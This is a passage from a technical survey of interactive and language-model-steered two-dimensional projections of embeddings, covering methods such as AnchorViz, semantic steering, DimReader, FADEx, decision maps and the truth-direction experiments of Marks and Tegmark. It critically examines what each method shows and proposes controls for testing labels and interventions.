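With r = 1 and two anchors, one at the right of the ring and one at the top, a document whose similarities to them are 0.6 and 0.2 lands at (0.75, 0.25). A document with similarities of 0.06 and 0.02 lands at the same point, because the formula keeps only the proportions. A dot near an anchor may therefore represent a document that is only slightly similar to that anchor's concept and even less similar to the others.

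AnchorViz is meant to help people find mistakes in a text classifier. In one of Suh and colleagues' examples, a food blogger building a classifier for recipe pages adds an anchor for restaurant menus. Some pages that gather near it are coloured to show that the classifier predicts "recipe". These are catering pages, a category the blogger hadn't thought of, so he labels them and adds an anchor for catering.

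Suh and colleagues tested AnchorViz in two user studies. In the first, which used a fixed classifier, documents people found using anchors were more likely to expose errors that the classifier's existing features couldn't correct. In the second, people built classifiers from scratch, either with AnchorViz or with keyword search and a program that suggested the documents with the least certain predictions. The classifiers were about equally accurate, but people using AnchorViz needed fewer labels and wrote features that generalised better. Most participants preferred AnchorViz. These results show that anchors help people find useful documents, but they are weaker evidence of how accurately people read the positions of the dots.

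### Categories named in a prompt

A language model can compare items with a concept even when no keyword or column captures it. Oliveira, Espadoto and colleagues (2025), in *Creating User-steerable Projections with Interactive Semantic Mapping*, let the user write a prompt with the possible answers, such as "day" or "night" for a photograph. Qwen, a vision-language model, answers the prompt for every item. CLIP, a model that represents images and texts in the same 512-dimensional space, then turns both the item and the answer into vectors x and y. The program plots the blend

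x′ = αx + (1 − α)y,

usually with α = 0.5.

They applied this to news articles, handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small photographs of animals and vehicles. They used t-SNE, UMAP and Isomap, which preserves distances measured along a neighbour graph. When they prompted for the datasets' own classes, the classes separated more clearly. For the animal and vehicle photographs, the silhouette score of the UMAP plot rose from 0.39 to 0.73.

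Other prompts rearranged the plots more visibly. Odd and even digits had been mixed together, but asking whether each digit was odd or even moved them to opposite sides. Asking whether clothes were modern or old-fashioned split the clothing plot into two regions. The day-or-night prompt worked less reliably, and Qwen classified at least one ship in evening light as a night scene.

Oliveira and colleagues also report that trustworthiness and continuity stayed about the same or rose in nearly all cases, and conclude that the adjusted plots reflect the original data at least as well as the unadjusted ones. But they don't make clear whether they compared each adjusted plot with the original vectors or the blended ones. They explain the scores by saying that blended data are easier to project, which suggests they used the blended vectors. In that case, the scores show that the plots are faithful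 to vectors that already contain the requested categories. The researchers report no test with readers.

### Grouping examples for a language model to describe

The user may not know the right categories in advance. In the method from *LLM-Augmented Semantic Steering of Text Embedding Projection Spaces* (Liu, Krokos and colleagues, 2026), the user groups a few documents, and a language model identifies what each group has in common and writes a "cluster card" for it, with a name, a short description and rules for what belongs. The model then compares every other document with the cards. If a card fits, the model writes a short text explaining how the document matches the concept. Otherwise, it leaves the document alone. The program blends the vector of this text with the document's own vector and redraws the plot.

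In a case study, 120 product reviews formed regions by product type after one set of examples and by positive or negative opinion after another.

For the measured tests, Liu and colleagues used 112 visualisation papers in four groups, with GPT-5.1 as the language model and simulated users who picked five papers per group at random. They doubled the silhouette score and treated 1 as ideal. They also counted how many of each dot's ten nearest dots belonged to its own group. The unadjusted UMAP plot scored 0.21 and 0.55 on these measures. Giving the added text more weight raised the scores as follows:

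| Weight of the added text | Rise in doubled silhouette | Rise in same-group neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

The separation was clearest at a weight of 1, where the program discards each document's original vector and plots only GPT-5.1's description of it. GPT-5.1 described about 13% of the remaining papers when given one example per group, and about 96% when given five.

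Asking a language model about every document is expensive for large collections. Liu, Krokos and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Semantic Steering of Embedding Projections*, replace these requests with a single one that describes all the groups. For each group, the program averages the vector of its description with the centre of the user's examples to get a prototype. It then pulls each document towards the prototypes it resembles. The strength of the pull is

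λ = 0.9 / (1 + e^{−20(s − b)}),

where s is the document's cosine similarity to its best-matching prototype and b is halfway between the average similarities of the examples inside and outside that group.

According to the paper, ambiguous items move only slightly, but the default settings can move them further than that. A document exactly at the halfway point has λ = 0.45, so the prototype makes up nearly half of its new vector. The program leaves a document unchanged only if it is at least about 0.07 below the halfway point for every group.

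Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on 5,000 articles about COVID-19 in four equal categories, using GPT-5.4 and five simulated examples per category:

| Measure | One request per article | One request in total |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in doubled silhouette | 0.259 | 0.302 |
| Rise in same-group neighbours | 0.071 | 0.023 |
| Articles assigned to the right category | 80% | 70% |
| Cost of one adjustment | $32.35 | $0.025 |

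The cheaper method's lead in silhouette score is within the variation between its three runs. Its lower accuracy matters more to a reader. Of the articles it moved, 21% matched the wrong category best, so a plot can look tidier while many of its dots move towards the wrong group. The method also worked on photographs, choosing the right category for 70% of 2,583 images of 12 human actions.

### Dragging images until a model names the concept

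*Drag, Infer, Reproject* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes CriterionSI, a system that infers the concept from individual drags. It shows a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) the image the user moved, the three images nearest its old position and the three nearest its new one. The model suggests up to three concepts that might explain the move. Once the same concept has been the top suggestion over several drags, the system adopts it and asks the model to give every image a value, such as "joyful" or "relaxed" for mood.

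With each later drag, the program shortens the target distance between images with the same value by 30% and lengthens it by 30% for other pairs. It then places the dots to match these targets as closely as it can, while keeping the most recently dragged images where the user put them.

In one simulated session, the user grouped images by mood. After five drags, the model's top suggestion was "social context", with mood close behind. On the sixth drag, the user put an image of a jumping man next to one of someone blowing bubbles, and the system adopted mood as the concept. At the 28th drag, the model briefly ranked "recreational activity" first, but one contrary suggestion was not enough to change the concept.

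The quantitative test used 72 photographs in three mood classes. With mood labels from Gemini, CriterionSI raised the average silhouette score from about 0 to 0.44 after 40 simulated drags. Reweighting the columns, as Han and colleagues do, raised it only slightly above 0.1. CriterionSI reached 0.84 when correct mood labels replaced Gemini's. A version that received the concept and the correct labels but no drags reached 0.65. Liu and colleagues modelled this version on Oliveira and colleagues' method, but it isn't the system Oliveira and colleagues published.

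These scores probably overstate what the drags achieved. The simulated user moved each image towards others of the same class, and 40 drags cover more than half of the 72 images. The paper attributes the gap between 0.84 and 0.65 to the drags, but some of it may come from placing so many images by their correct labels. A score for the 32 untouched images would be more convincing.

The inferred concept can also differ from the intended one. When the simulated user was grouping images by action, the system sometimes inferred body posture instead. Liu and colleagues saw no clear drop in performance, because the two concepts divide the images in similar ways. The difference matters little to a user who only wants to sort photographs, but more to a researcher who wants to know which of the two concepts a model represents.

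### Whether the groups come from the model or the user

The main objection to all these methods is that they draw the groups the user asked for whether or not the model represents them. The strength of this objection depends on what the program changes. One useful test is whether the program can move apart two items that have exactly the same representation and that the user has not dragged. If it can, the separation must come from something other than the representation.

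| Method | What changes | Can identical representations separate? |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted projection pursuit | Axes | No |
| Dis-Function, Han and colleagues | Distance function | No |
| Spathis and colleagues | Projection function | No |
| DeepSI | The network | Yes |
| Oliveira and colleagues | Vectors, by adding a label | Yes |
| Steering with one request per document | Vectors, by adding a description | Yes |
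| Steering with one request in total | Vectors, by a pull towards prototypes | No |
| CriterionSI | Distances on the page | Yes |

AnchorViz is not in the table because it places documents by the words in them, without using a model's representation.

A "yes" in the last column means that the view can show a distinction that is absent from the representation. The odd and even digits may be an example. CLIP's vectors might contain information about parity, but the plot would separate the digits even if they didn't, because Qwen's answers contain the words "odd" and "even". A method with a "no" can still exaggerate a trivial difference or fit one that arose by chance.

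Blending can easily create groups where none existed. Suppose all sentences are about 1 apart, so the table has no clusters, and a coin flip gives each sentence one of two labels. Suppose the two label vectors are also 1 apart, in a direction unrelated to the differences between sentences. After blending the sentence and label vectors equally, sentences with the same label are 0.5 apart, and sentences with different labels are √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 apart. The silhouette score rises from 0 to about 0.29, and every sentence's nearest neighbours now share its label, so t-SNE or UMAP would probably draw two separate groups.

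CriterionSI can have the same problem. After the starting layout, it calculates target distances from the current positions on the page and the language model's values, without using the image vectors again. The targets therefore keep pushing apart any groups that the language model has named.

The best defence of steering a projection is that many users don't want a picture of the representation. The steering papers describe a plot as a workspace that should fit the user's purpose, and argue that faithfulness to the original vectors accounts for only part of its value. This is a good defence for someone sorting reviews, because the reviews really are positive or negative and the user can read them to check. The cluster cards also help, because they show how the language model has interpreted the groups and the user can correct it.

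The defence fails when the plot is supposed to show what a model represents. If the researcher groups some sarcastic sentences and a language model finds the rest, two separate clusters show that the language model can recognise sarcasm in the text, but not that the layer she is studying encodes it.

The published tests don't settle this, because most measure agreement with the same groups that supplied the examples, so a high score means the system did what the user asked. In the two text experiments, the groups were also visible before any adjustment. On average, 55% of a dot's ten nearest dots belonged to its own group for the visualisation papers and 78% for the COVID-19 articles, while random positions would give about 26% and 25%. These experiments therefore sharpened distinctions that were already there, and give little evidence about what happens when a representation lacks the requested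 distinction.

### Four checks

The researcher should first check the new view on items that she didn't use in the adjustment. She could drag 20 sentences whose type she knows, and then measure how well the view separates questions from statements among the remaining 1,980. This test works for methods that change axes, weights or the projection function. It isn't enough when a language model reads each held-out sentence, because the model can group the sentences correctly without using the representation. In that case she has to place them using only their original vectors.

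The steering method that makes one request per article reached 80% accuracy, which measures how well GPT-5.4 sorts articles by reading them. The method that makes one request in total reached 70%. Its program assigns each article by comparing the article's original vector with the prototypes, so this result is evidence about the vectors. The program still assigned 64% of the articles correctly when it used only the centres of the five examples, without the written descriptions, compared with 25% by chance.

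Next, she can compare the result with the unadjusted space. She trains a probe for the concept on the original 768 columns and counts how many of each sentence's ten nearest neighbours in those columns share its value for the concept. If the probe does no better than chance on new sentences and the neighbours are an even mixture of values, clear clusters in the adjusted plot probably come from the adjustment.

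The most direct control is to test a nonsense concept. For a dragging method, she sorts 20 random sentences into two arbitrary groups, drags them apart and checks that the other sentences don't form similar groups. For a method that blends in text, she flips a coin for each sentence and adds one of two nonsense labels with the same weight as the real ones. If the nonsense labels produce clusters as clear as the real concept did, the real concept's clusters are not evidence about the representation. She can also ask the language model to describe a random group. If it returns a confident, specific description, its description of her real group is weaker evidence.

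The steering experiment with 112 papers included a weaker control, which replaced each description with random text from the same document. This lowered the doubled silhouette by between 0.09 and 0.23, so adding arbitrary text doesn't help. But random passages don't give the members of a group anything in common, so the control can't show whether a consistent but meaningless label would have separated the papers just as well.

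The view should show how much the adjustment changed. The researcher can put the original and adjusted plots side by side and colour each dot by how many of its ten nearest rows in the original table are still among its ten nearest dots. She should calculate trustworthiness and continuity against the original table, and state the weight of any added text. Oliveira and colleagues' method also allows her to vary that weight with a slider. Groups that appear at a low weight have more support from the original vectors than groups that need a high one, although she should test the nonsense labels over the same range of weights for comparison.

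### When to drag, name or answer

Dragging points suits people who, like the plant scientists with their pods, can recognise similar items but can't say what makes them similar. It works best when the relevant information is already in the table and a few examples can show it. For studying a model, a method that changes only the axes or the column weights is safer, because the researcher can apply the result to new rows and see which columns it used.

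Naming a concept is faster when the user can put it into words and wants to organise a large collection. It needs no examples, and another person can check the wording. If the concept is still vague, the user can compromise by grouping a few examples and having a language model describe them. In either case, the user should treat the result as a sorted collection and use a probe to test claims about the representation.

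Answering questions is better when the researcher already has correct labels and wants other people to read the view. A user who drags dots or names a concept knows what the groups are supposed to be, and may see them in a plot where no one else can. The researcher can also use the methods in sequence, dragging a few sentences to find a promising pair of axes, running the checks on the remaining sentences, and then testing the view on readers who took no part in arranging it.

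## Explaining what the axes, positions and regions mean

A reader can see two clear groups in a plot of the 2,000 sentences without knowing what separates them. Icke and Rosenberg described this as the difference between visual and semantic interpretability. To explain the plot, the researcher has to connect positions in it with properties of the inputs that she can name. How she does this depends on whether the projection has a formula and whether the columns of the table have names.

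### Loadings and arrows

Loadings are the weights that a linear view gives to the original columns. Suppose the table has only two columns, sentence length and number of commas, both standardised, with a correlation of 0.8. The first principal component is then 0.71 × length + 0.71 × commas, and the second is 0.71 × length − 0.71 × commas. The first axis runs from short sentences with few commas to long sentences with many. The second is high for sentences with few commas for their length.

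A biplot adds an arrow for each column, with the column's two loadings as the coordinates of the tip. Here the arrow for length ends at (0.71, 0.71) and the arrow for commas at (0.71, −0.71). Each arrow shows how a dot would move if its value in that column rose by one standard deviation and the other column stayed the same.

These two arrows are at right angles, although the columns are strongly correlated. Some programs therefore multiply each loading by the standard deviation along its axis, which moves the tips to (0.95, 0.32) and (0.95, −0.32). The cosine of the angle between the arrows is now 0.8, equal to the correlation, but their lengths no longer show how far a dot moves. With more than two columns, the angles match the correlations only approximately. The caption should specify which kind of arrow the plot uses.

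### When the columns have no names

A biplot of the researcher's real table would have 768 arrows with labels such as "column 412". The squared loadings on each axis add up to 1, so a typical loading is only about 0.036. Even if one column had a much larger loading, she still wouldn't know what it stands for.

A reader can work out what the horizontal axis means by looking at example inputs, for instance by dividing the axis into ten equal segments and reading five random sentences from each. Reading only the two ends is quicker but riskier, because a few unusual sentences can occupy the ends while a different property determines the order in the middle.

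She can also draw a concept as an arrow. If v is a direction of length 1 in the 768-dimensional space, such as the average question minus the average statement, scaled to length 1, its arrow on the page is Wv. When the two axes are perpendicular unit vectors, an arrow has length 1 only if the concept lies entirely in the plane of the plot. A random direction has an arrow about √(2/768) ≈ 0.05 long, so if the "question" arrow is that short, the plot shows almost nothing of the concept.

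The third option is a text description. A person or a language model reads sentences from both ends of the axis and writes down how they differ, much like the cluster cards in the previous section. This description is a guess based on a few examples, so it needs testing. An axis set by hand already has a name, but that name needs testing too.

### DimReader's axis lines

t-SNE and UMAP have no loadings. The researcher can still ask where a dot would move if its input were slightly different, although the answer may vary from one part of the plot to another.

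*DimReader* (Faust, Glickenstein and Scheidegger, 2017) turns these movements into curved grid lines. The user chooses a small change to the input, such as a slight increase in one column. The program then calculates how each dot would move, fits a smooth surface over the page so that its uphill direction matches those movements, and draws the surface's contour lines. If a dot's input changed in the chosen way, the dot would move across the nearest lines.

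DimReader finds the movements by running the projection's own code with dual numbers, which store a value together with its rate of change. For example, squaring 3 with a rate of 1 gives 9 with a rate of 6. In each run, DimReader changes a random half of the inputs, and it repeats this until it has covered them all, so the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Changing one input per run would take as many runs as there are inputs. Applying the same change to all of them at once would shift the whole table, which leaves the plot as it was.

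Faust and colleagues take a further shortcut with t-SNE. They run it with ordinary numbers until the plot settles, then run one more step with dual numbers. This step gives the direction in which a dot first moves, which may not be toward where it would finally settle.

Lines are close together where dots move a long way, because the slope of the surface equals the size of the movement. Readers could misread this spacing, since stretching an axis on ordinary graph paper moves its grid lines further apart.

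Faust and colleagues tried DimReader on measurements of three species of iris. With PCA, the lines were straight, parallel and evenly spaced, as they should be for a linear projection. Isomap gave a similar-looking plot, but its lines showed that sepal width strongly affected the positions of some flowers of one species and affected the other two species much less. With locally linear embedding (LLE), an older neighbour-based method, one cluster formed an arc, and no lines crossed it in a way that explained its shape. Faust and colleagues take this as a sign that the arc is an artefact.

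DimReader can also search for the change to the data that moves the dots most, which is useful when the columns have no names. On pictures of clothing plotted with t-SNE, one such change filled in the arch of a high-heeled shoe, which suggests that the plot was sensitive to the difference between heels and flat shoes. These examples are demonstrations, though, and Faust and colleagues checked the iris results mainly by eye.

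### FADEx

DimReader needs the projection's source code. Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues (2026), in *FADEx*, need only the table and the finished plot. For each row x, their program finds its nearest neighbours in the table and looks up where their dots are. It then fits a matrix J, with two rows and one column per feature, so that for each neighbour x′

(position of x′) − (position of x) ≈ J(x′ − x).

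The fit gives closer neighbours more weight, and a small penalty keeps the entries of J from getting too large. Column j of J is an arrow that shows where the dot would move if feature j increased slightly.

The program also breaks J down into the two perpendicular directions v₁ and v₂ in the table that it maps onto the page, and the factors λ₁ ≥ λ₂ by which it stretches them. The largest factor, λ₁, serves as a measure of local distortion, with values above 1 for stretching and below 1 for shrinking. The importance of feature j is

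φ_j = |v₁ⱼ x_j| + (λ₂/λ₁) |v₂ⱼ x_j|.

Because the formula multiplies by the feature's value x_j, a feature's importance depends on where zero is. Suppose feature 1 moves the dot 2 units to the right for every unit of increase, feature 2 moves it 1 unit up, and their values are 1 and 3. Their scores are 1 × 1 = 1 and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the feature with the weaker effect ranks higher. If the researcher centres her columns first, a feature at its average value scores 0 however strongly it moves the dot. The arrows avoid this problem because they don't depend on where zero is.

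It also weakens one of the tests of FADEx. Meneses and colleagues generated 2,000 points with 12 features in three clusters, and shifted a different set of four features in each cluster by 2 units up or down. On average, FADEx gave the highest importance to each cluster's four shifted features. But the unshifted values lay between 0 and 1, so the shifted ones were on average at least three times as large in absolute value, and a score using only |x_j| would probably have identified them too.

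Meneses and colleagues ran a better test of J by fitting it to 70% of a row's neighbours and comparing the predicted and actual directions of the other 30%. The directions agreed well when the number of neighbours was suitable, often around 10% of the dataset. Agreement was better at high perplexities, which give smoother plots. On a rolled-up sheet of points, agreement usually fell as the neighbourhood grew, because the sheet curves.

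They also removed the 15 most important features from the images of one handwritten digit and made the plot again. The digit's cluster largely broke up. In further tests, removing between 1 and 15 of the most important features did more damage than removing random ones. Removing the features with the largest values would have been a stricter comparison.

The distortion measure was less convincing on wide tables. Meneses and colleagues correlated it with the ratio between average neighbour distances on the page and in the table. The correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.92 on the four datasets with at most 34 columns, but from 0.37 to 0.78 on the three with 166 or more.

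The case study closest to the researcher's problem used 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs. An image classifier turned each photograph into 512 numbers, which t-SNE used to plot the photographs in two dimensions. The numbers had no names, but each was the average of a small map over the photograph, so the program could highlight the part of the picture where that map was active. In two small clusters that contained both cats and dogs, the highlights fell on fences and wire grids. For a cat plotted among the dogs, they fell on its legs, as they did for a dog nearby.

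A column of sentence representations has no such map. With 200 neighbours and 768 columns, the fit is also underdetermined, since many matrices J would reproduce the neighbours' positions equally well. The importance of a single column therefore depends partly on the penalty and on the preliminary PCA that the program runs on tables with more than 50 columns. Multiplying J by a concept direction v makes more sense. If v is the direction for questions, Jv shows which way the dot would move if the sentence became slightly more like a question, and the researcher can test this on held-out neighbours.

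### MEDALLION

*MEDALLION* (Jung, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to copy an existing plot and then explains the network. The network f̂ takes a row x and outputs two coordinates, and training minimises the average squared distance between these and the row's actual position in the plot. The network resembles a parametric t-SNE, except that it learns to match a finished plot.

Jung and colleagues explain the network with Integrated Gradients, which compares x with a baseline input x⁰, such as a blank image. For one of the two coordinates, feature j gets the score

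(x_j − x⁰_j) ∫₀¹ ∂f̂/∂x_j (x⁰ + t(x − x⁰)) dt.

To score feature j, the method moves the input in a straight line from the baseline to x, averages the coordinate's sensitivity to j along the way, and multiplies that average by the change in j. The scores for all features add up to the change in the coordinate. For example, if the coordinate were x₁x₂, moving from (0, 0) to (2, 3) would raise it from 0 to 6, and each feature would get a score of 3. The program then adds each feature's absolute scores for the two coordinates.

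For a t-SNE plot of small images of handwritten digits, Jung and colleagues compared each image's scores with the pixels that mattered to two classifiers trained on the digit labels. They tested the copying network alone and a version called MEDAL, which also trains a second network to reconstruct the image from the dot. BIR and LIMEADE are earlier methods that fit a simple model around each point. The table gives the average correlations:

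| Method | Neural network classifier | Random forest classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Copying network | 0.377 | 0.355 |
| MEDAL | 0.342 | 0.291 |
| BIR | −0.010 | 0.114 |
| LIMEADE | −0.016 | 0.040 |

The first column probably makes MEDALLION look better than it is, because Jung and colleagues also used Integrated Gradients to explain the neural network classifier. If both calculations start from a blank image, both give every blank pixel a score of exactly 0. The random forest comparison doesn't have this problem. However, neither classifier is a true standard, since t-SNE didn't use the labels and could have arranged the digits by other features.

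The results on gene measurements are easier to judge, because biologists already know which genes mark many types of cell. In a t-SNE plot of immune cells from melanoma patients, based on 6,912 genes, the top-scoring genes for B cells included the markers CD79B and MS4A1. Natural killer cells had no region of their own, but their top genes included the markers NKG7 and GNLY. In a plot of mouse brain cells, the method found known markers for several types. For astrocytes, which MEDAL reconstructed poorly, the top ten genes included no consistent markers, and Jung and colleagues advise caution about labelling those cells.

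A network can copy a plot's coordinates without using the same features as the method that made the plot. For example, if two columns are always equal, t-SNE gives them the same influence on every distance, but the network can ignore one and still copy the plot perfectly. The network's importance scores would then wrongly indicate that the ignored column doesn't affect the t-SNE plot. This problem is probably common in representations with many correlated columns.

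### Maps of a classifier's decisions

A decision map colours the whole plot, including the empty parts, by what a classifier would predict there. The program lays a grid of pixels over the plot, maps each pixel back to a full row of the table, runs the classifier on that row and colours the pixel by the prediction. For the researcher's table, the classifier could be a probe that separates questions from statements.

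Going from a position on the plot back to a row of the table requires an inverse projection. *UnProjection* (Espadoto, Appleby and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network called NNInv to output the row each dot came from, given the dot's two coordinates. The trained network can then produce a row for any other position. On a plot of handwritten digits, a user who moves the mouse from a 0 to a 6 sees images that gradually change from one to the other.

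With all values scaled to between 0 and 1, the best networks had an average error per value of 0.012 for a rolled-up sheet in three dimensions, 0.062 for the digits and 0.073 for pictures of clothing. For artificial clusters in 50 dimensions, the five best networks had widely different sizes but all had errors of about 0.037, so they had probably reached the limit of what two coordinates can reveal about 50 numbers.

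Many rows share each spot, but an inverse projection can return only one of them, and no network can remove this limit. In *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, Wang and Telea (2024) give the example of points on a sphere, where a flat linear projection puts a point from the front and one from the back in the same place.

The choice of inverse can decide what the map shows. In the earlier three-column example, PCA keeps columns A and B, but only column C separates questions from statements. The usual inverse of PCA fills in the missing column with its average, so C = 0 at every pixel. The classifier labels a point "question" only if C is above zero, so the whole map has the colour for "statement", even though the classifier labels about half the plotted sentences as questions.

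The colours therefore show the classifier's answers on one surface inside the original space. Wang and Telea showed this with two species of iris and only three measurements, which let them draw the whole space. They trained six kinds of classifier and used three map programs: DBM, which combines UMAP with NNInv; SDBM, which learns both directions together; and the method from *DeepView* (2019), which also takes the classifier into account when it places the dots. In every case, the map covered a curved surface running through the data, and the boundary on the map was the line where this surface crossed the real decision boundary.

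The maps showed whether a classifier's boundary was smooth or jagged, but they could miss whole features of it. The decision tree had two separate zones for one species, and only DBM's map showed both. DBM and SDBM gave smooth surfaces that lay some distance from many of the flowers, while DeepView's surface was rougher and stayed closer to them.

Wang and Telea also estimated the dimension of the surfaces for data with more columns and always found two, as expected, since a smooth function of two coordinates can't fill a larger space. In the earlier *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models*, Wang, Machado and Telea (2023) found that none of the three programs was consistently better than the others.

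The researcher can check a map by comparing the colour under each dot with the classifier's answer for the real sentence. In the three-column example, the two would agree only about half the time. Even good agreement doesn't test the empty areas, which have no real sentences. To test those, she can add a fixed amount of a missing direction to every row before it goes to the classifier and see whether the colours change. In the example, setting C to 1 instead of 0 would switch the whole map to "question". If the probe's weight vector lies in the plane of a linear view, the missing directions make no difference and the map is exact.

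### Searching for concept directions

The concept arrows described above require the researcher to have a concept in mind. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (Janik and Sankaran, 2022) looks for directions that matter to a classifier before anyone has named them. It builds on TCAV, a 2017 method that moves each item's representation slightly along a direction and calculates whether the probability of a class rises. The direction's score is the share of that class's items for which the probability rises.

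The first proposal is to score many random directions and keep those that pass a statistical test. If 500 directions have no real effect, testing each one at the 5% level would still select about 25. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits these false positives by comparing the j-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × j/500, so the smallest has to be below 0.0001 to pass by itself.

The first version of this test is flawed because it compares random directions with other random directions, so its p-values would be evenly spread between 0 and 1 (apart from ties) whatever the classifier had learned. Janik and Sankaran's experiment used a different version, which measures how much each direction's effect varies between items, fits a curve to the bulk of these values and selects directions far out in the tail. A direction that passes is unusual among random directions, but it may not have a meaning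 people would recognise.

The test used 2,000 points in a square, with one class in a central disc and the other two above and below it. A network with 20 hidden units learned the classes. Most of the directions selected for the upper and lower classes were vertical, which matches the boundary between them. The directions selected for the disc pointed many ways.

This would be much harder with 768 columns. Among 500 random directions, the one closest to a given concept typically has a cosine of about 0.6 with it in 20 dimensions, but only about 0.1 in 768. Janik and Sankaran suggest sampling more directions when there are more data.

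In Janik and Sankaran's second method, which is interactive, the user turns an arrow on a PCA plot of image representations. The images of a chosen class change colour according to whether moving in that direction makes the class more likely, and the program displays example images that lie along the arrow. For the class "flagpole", one arrow with a high score led to pictures of masts and bridge pillars. But each representation had 190,608 numbers, and the first principal component accounted for less than 2% of their variance, so the user could explore only a small part of the space. Janik and Sankaran present both methods as ways to find candidates that must then be confirmed separately.

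### Testing a label

A researcher can test any label for an axis or region by using it to predict where new inputs will land, whether the label came from loadings, examples, a language model or a search. For example, if they think the horizontal axis runs from statements to questions, they can predict that new statements will land toward one end and new questions toward the other.

1. She writes the label down with a rule that can fail, such as "questions land to the right of 0, statements to the left".
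2. She writes down at least one wrong but plausible label, such as "short sentences land to the right of 0, long ones to the left".
3. She collects new sentences, including many for which the two labels disagree, such as long questions and short statements.
4. Someone who hasn't seen the plot predicts each sentence's side from each label.
5. She places the sentences using the existing projection, without refitting it, and counts the correct predictions.

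The sentences on which the labels disagree are the informative ones, because exactly one label is right about each. If "question" is right for 30 of 40 such sentences, the result is hard to attribute to chance, since 40 coin flips would give at least 30 heads only about 0.1% of the time. If the split is close to 20 and 20, the test gives no reason to prefer "question". Pairs such as "The train is late" and "Is the train late?" are also useful, because they differ in little except sentence type.

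A region's label has to predict both which sentences land inside the region and which land outside it. New chess sentences should land inside the "chess" region, and sentences about draughts or card games should land outside it. The researcher should use similar numbers of each, so that always predicting "outside" scores only about 50%.

A label from another part of the plot makes a good extra control, particularly when a language model writes the labels. Vague labels such as "expresses a personal view" fit many sentences, and this control shows how well a label can score without being about the region. The test also requires a layout made without using the label, so it can't be used with the steering methods that blend the label's text into the vectors.

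## Reading two-dimensional views of language-model activations

A label that predicts where new sentences land describes the plot correctly, but the model may not use what the plot shows. A researcher can test this by changing the vector at one layer while the model runs and seeing how its next word changes. Several studies since 2023 have combined a plot with this kind of test.

### True and false statements

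Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, plotted simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They used the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta.

They first had to decide which vectors to plot. They ran the model on a false statement that placed Chicago in Canada, and replaced a single vector with the corresponding one from a run that had "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". They repeated this for every token and layer, and recorded how much each replacement moved the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". One influential group of vectors was at the end of the statement, so for the 13-billion-parameter version they plotted the vector at the full stop in layer 15.

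Marks and Tegmark used PCA, which ignores labels, so the true and false labels only set the colours of the points. For statements on one topic with one sentence pattern, the true and false ones separated clearly on the first two components, partly because the datasets were built to vary in little except truth. When the activations came from the last word instead of the full stop, the first components sometimes grouped the statements by that word, such as all those ending in "China".

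Plots that combined datasets were less tidy. In the 13-billion-parameter version, true and false statements about cities separated along one axis, and their negations separated along another, roughly perpendicular axis. True and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated in opposite directions in that version, but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter version. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models may represent something like close association, as between Beijing and China. Close association goes with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones, so a plot of a single dataset can't distinguish association from truth.

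They then changed the vectors. They shifted each one along a probe's direction, far enough to turn an average false statement into an average true one by that probe's measure. The test statements were about Spanish translations, which none of the probes had seen in training. The score is the change in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), divided by the normal gap between true and false statements. If that difference is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, a shift that raises it from −0.6 to 0.3 scores 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. These are the results for the 13-billion version:

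| Training data for the direction | Logistic regression, false to true | Difference of means, false to true | Difference of means, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| City statements | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| City statements and negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The two kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well, but the difference of means changed the model's answers far more. This gap in their effect on answers was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter version. The earlier example with columns P and Q shows how the two directions can differ.

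The direction in the last row of the table comes from nonfactual text with a likely or unlikely last word, yet it turned "FALSE" into "TRUE" almost as well as the direction from city statements. Truth and text probability correlated at 0.95 in the translation statements, so this intervention can't separate them well. Negated statements provide better evidence because true ones are often improbable text. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on these statements, so the truth probes must have picked up something other than plausibility.

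### How to test the plotted plane

Marks and Tegmark moved vectors along a probe's direction, which supports the plot only indirectly. A more direct test changes only the part of the vector that the plot shows.

Let U be a matrix with 768 rows and 2 columns that holds the two plotted axes, perpendicular and of length 1. A vector h then has the coordinates z = Uᵀh. To move its dot to a new position z′ and leave everything else alone, the researcher replaces h with

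h′ = h + U(z′ − z)

and lets the model continue from there. To remove the plane's contribution, she sets z′ to the average position of all the dots. t-SNE and UMAP plots have no matrix U, so this test needs a linear view.

Before changing a vector to test a plot, a reader should predict a specific change in the model's behaviour, because any large enough change to a vector will disrupt the model. For example, if the plot seems to show days of the week, moving Monday's dot to Tuesday's place should move the answer to a date question forward by one day.

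She also needs to repeat the change in random planes, keeping its length the same. Removing a random plane removes only about 0.3% of a 768-dimensional vector's squared length on average, while the first two principal components may hold a third of the variance. If the lengths weren't matched, the plotted plane would look special simply because she had changed more of the vector.

If the behaviour changes as predicted, and the random planes have little effect, the model's output depends on the plotted component at that layer for those prompts. Other parts of the vector may carry the same information, and the empty areas between the dots may still not correspond to anything in the model.

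A negative result may mean that the model does not use the plane, that it recovers the answer from a copy elsewhere, or that later layers already have the information they need. The result is more convincing if another change of the same size does alter the behaviour.

### Days and months in a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for shapes that need at least two dimensions. For GPT-2, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that express each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They grouped entries with similar directions, rebuilt the vectors from one group at a time and plotted the results with PCA.

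In one group, the seven days appeared in calendar order around a circle, and in others the months and the years of the 20th century did the same. The circle was usually on the second and third components because the first tracked how strongly the group was active, so the default plot of the first two would have hidden it.

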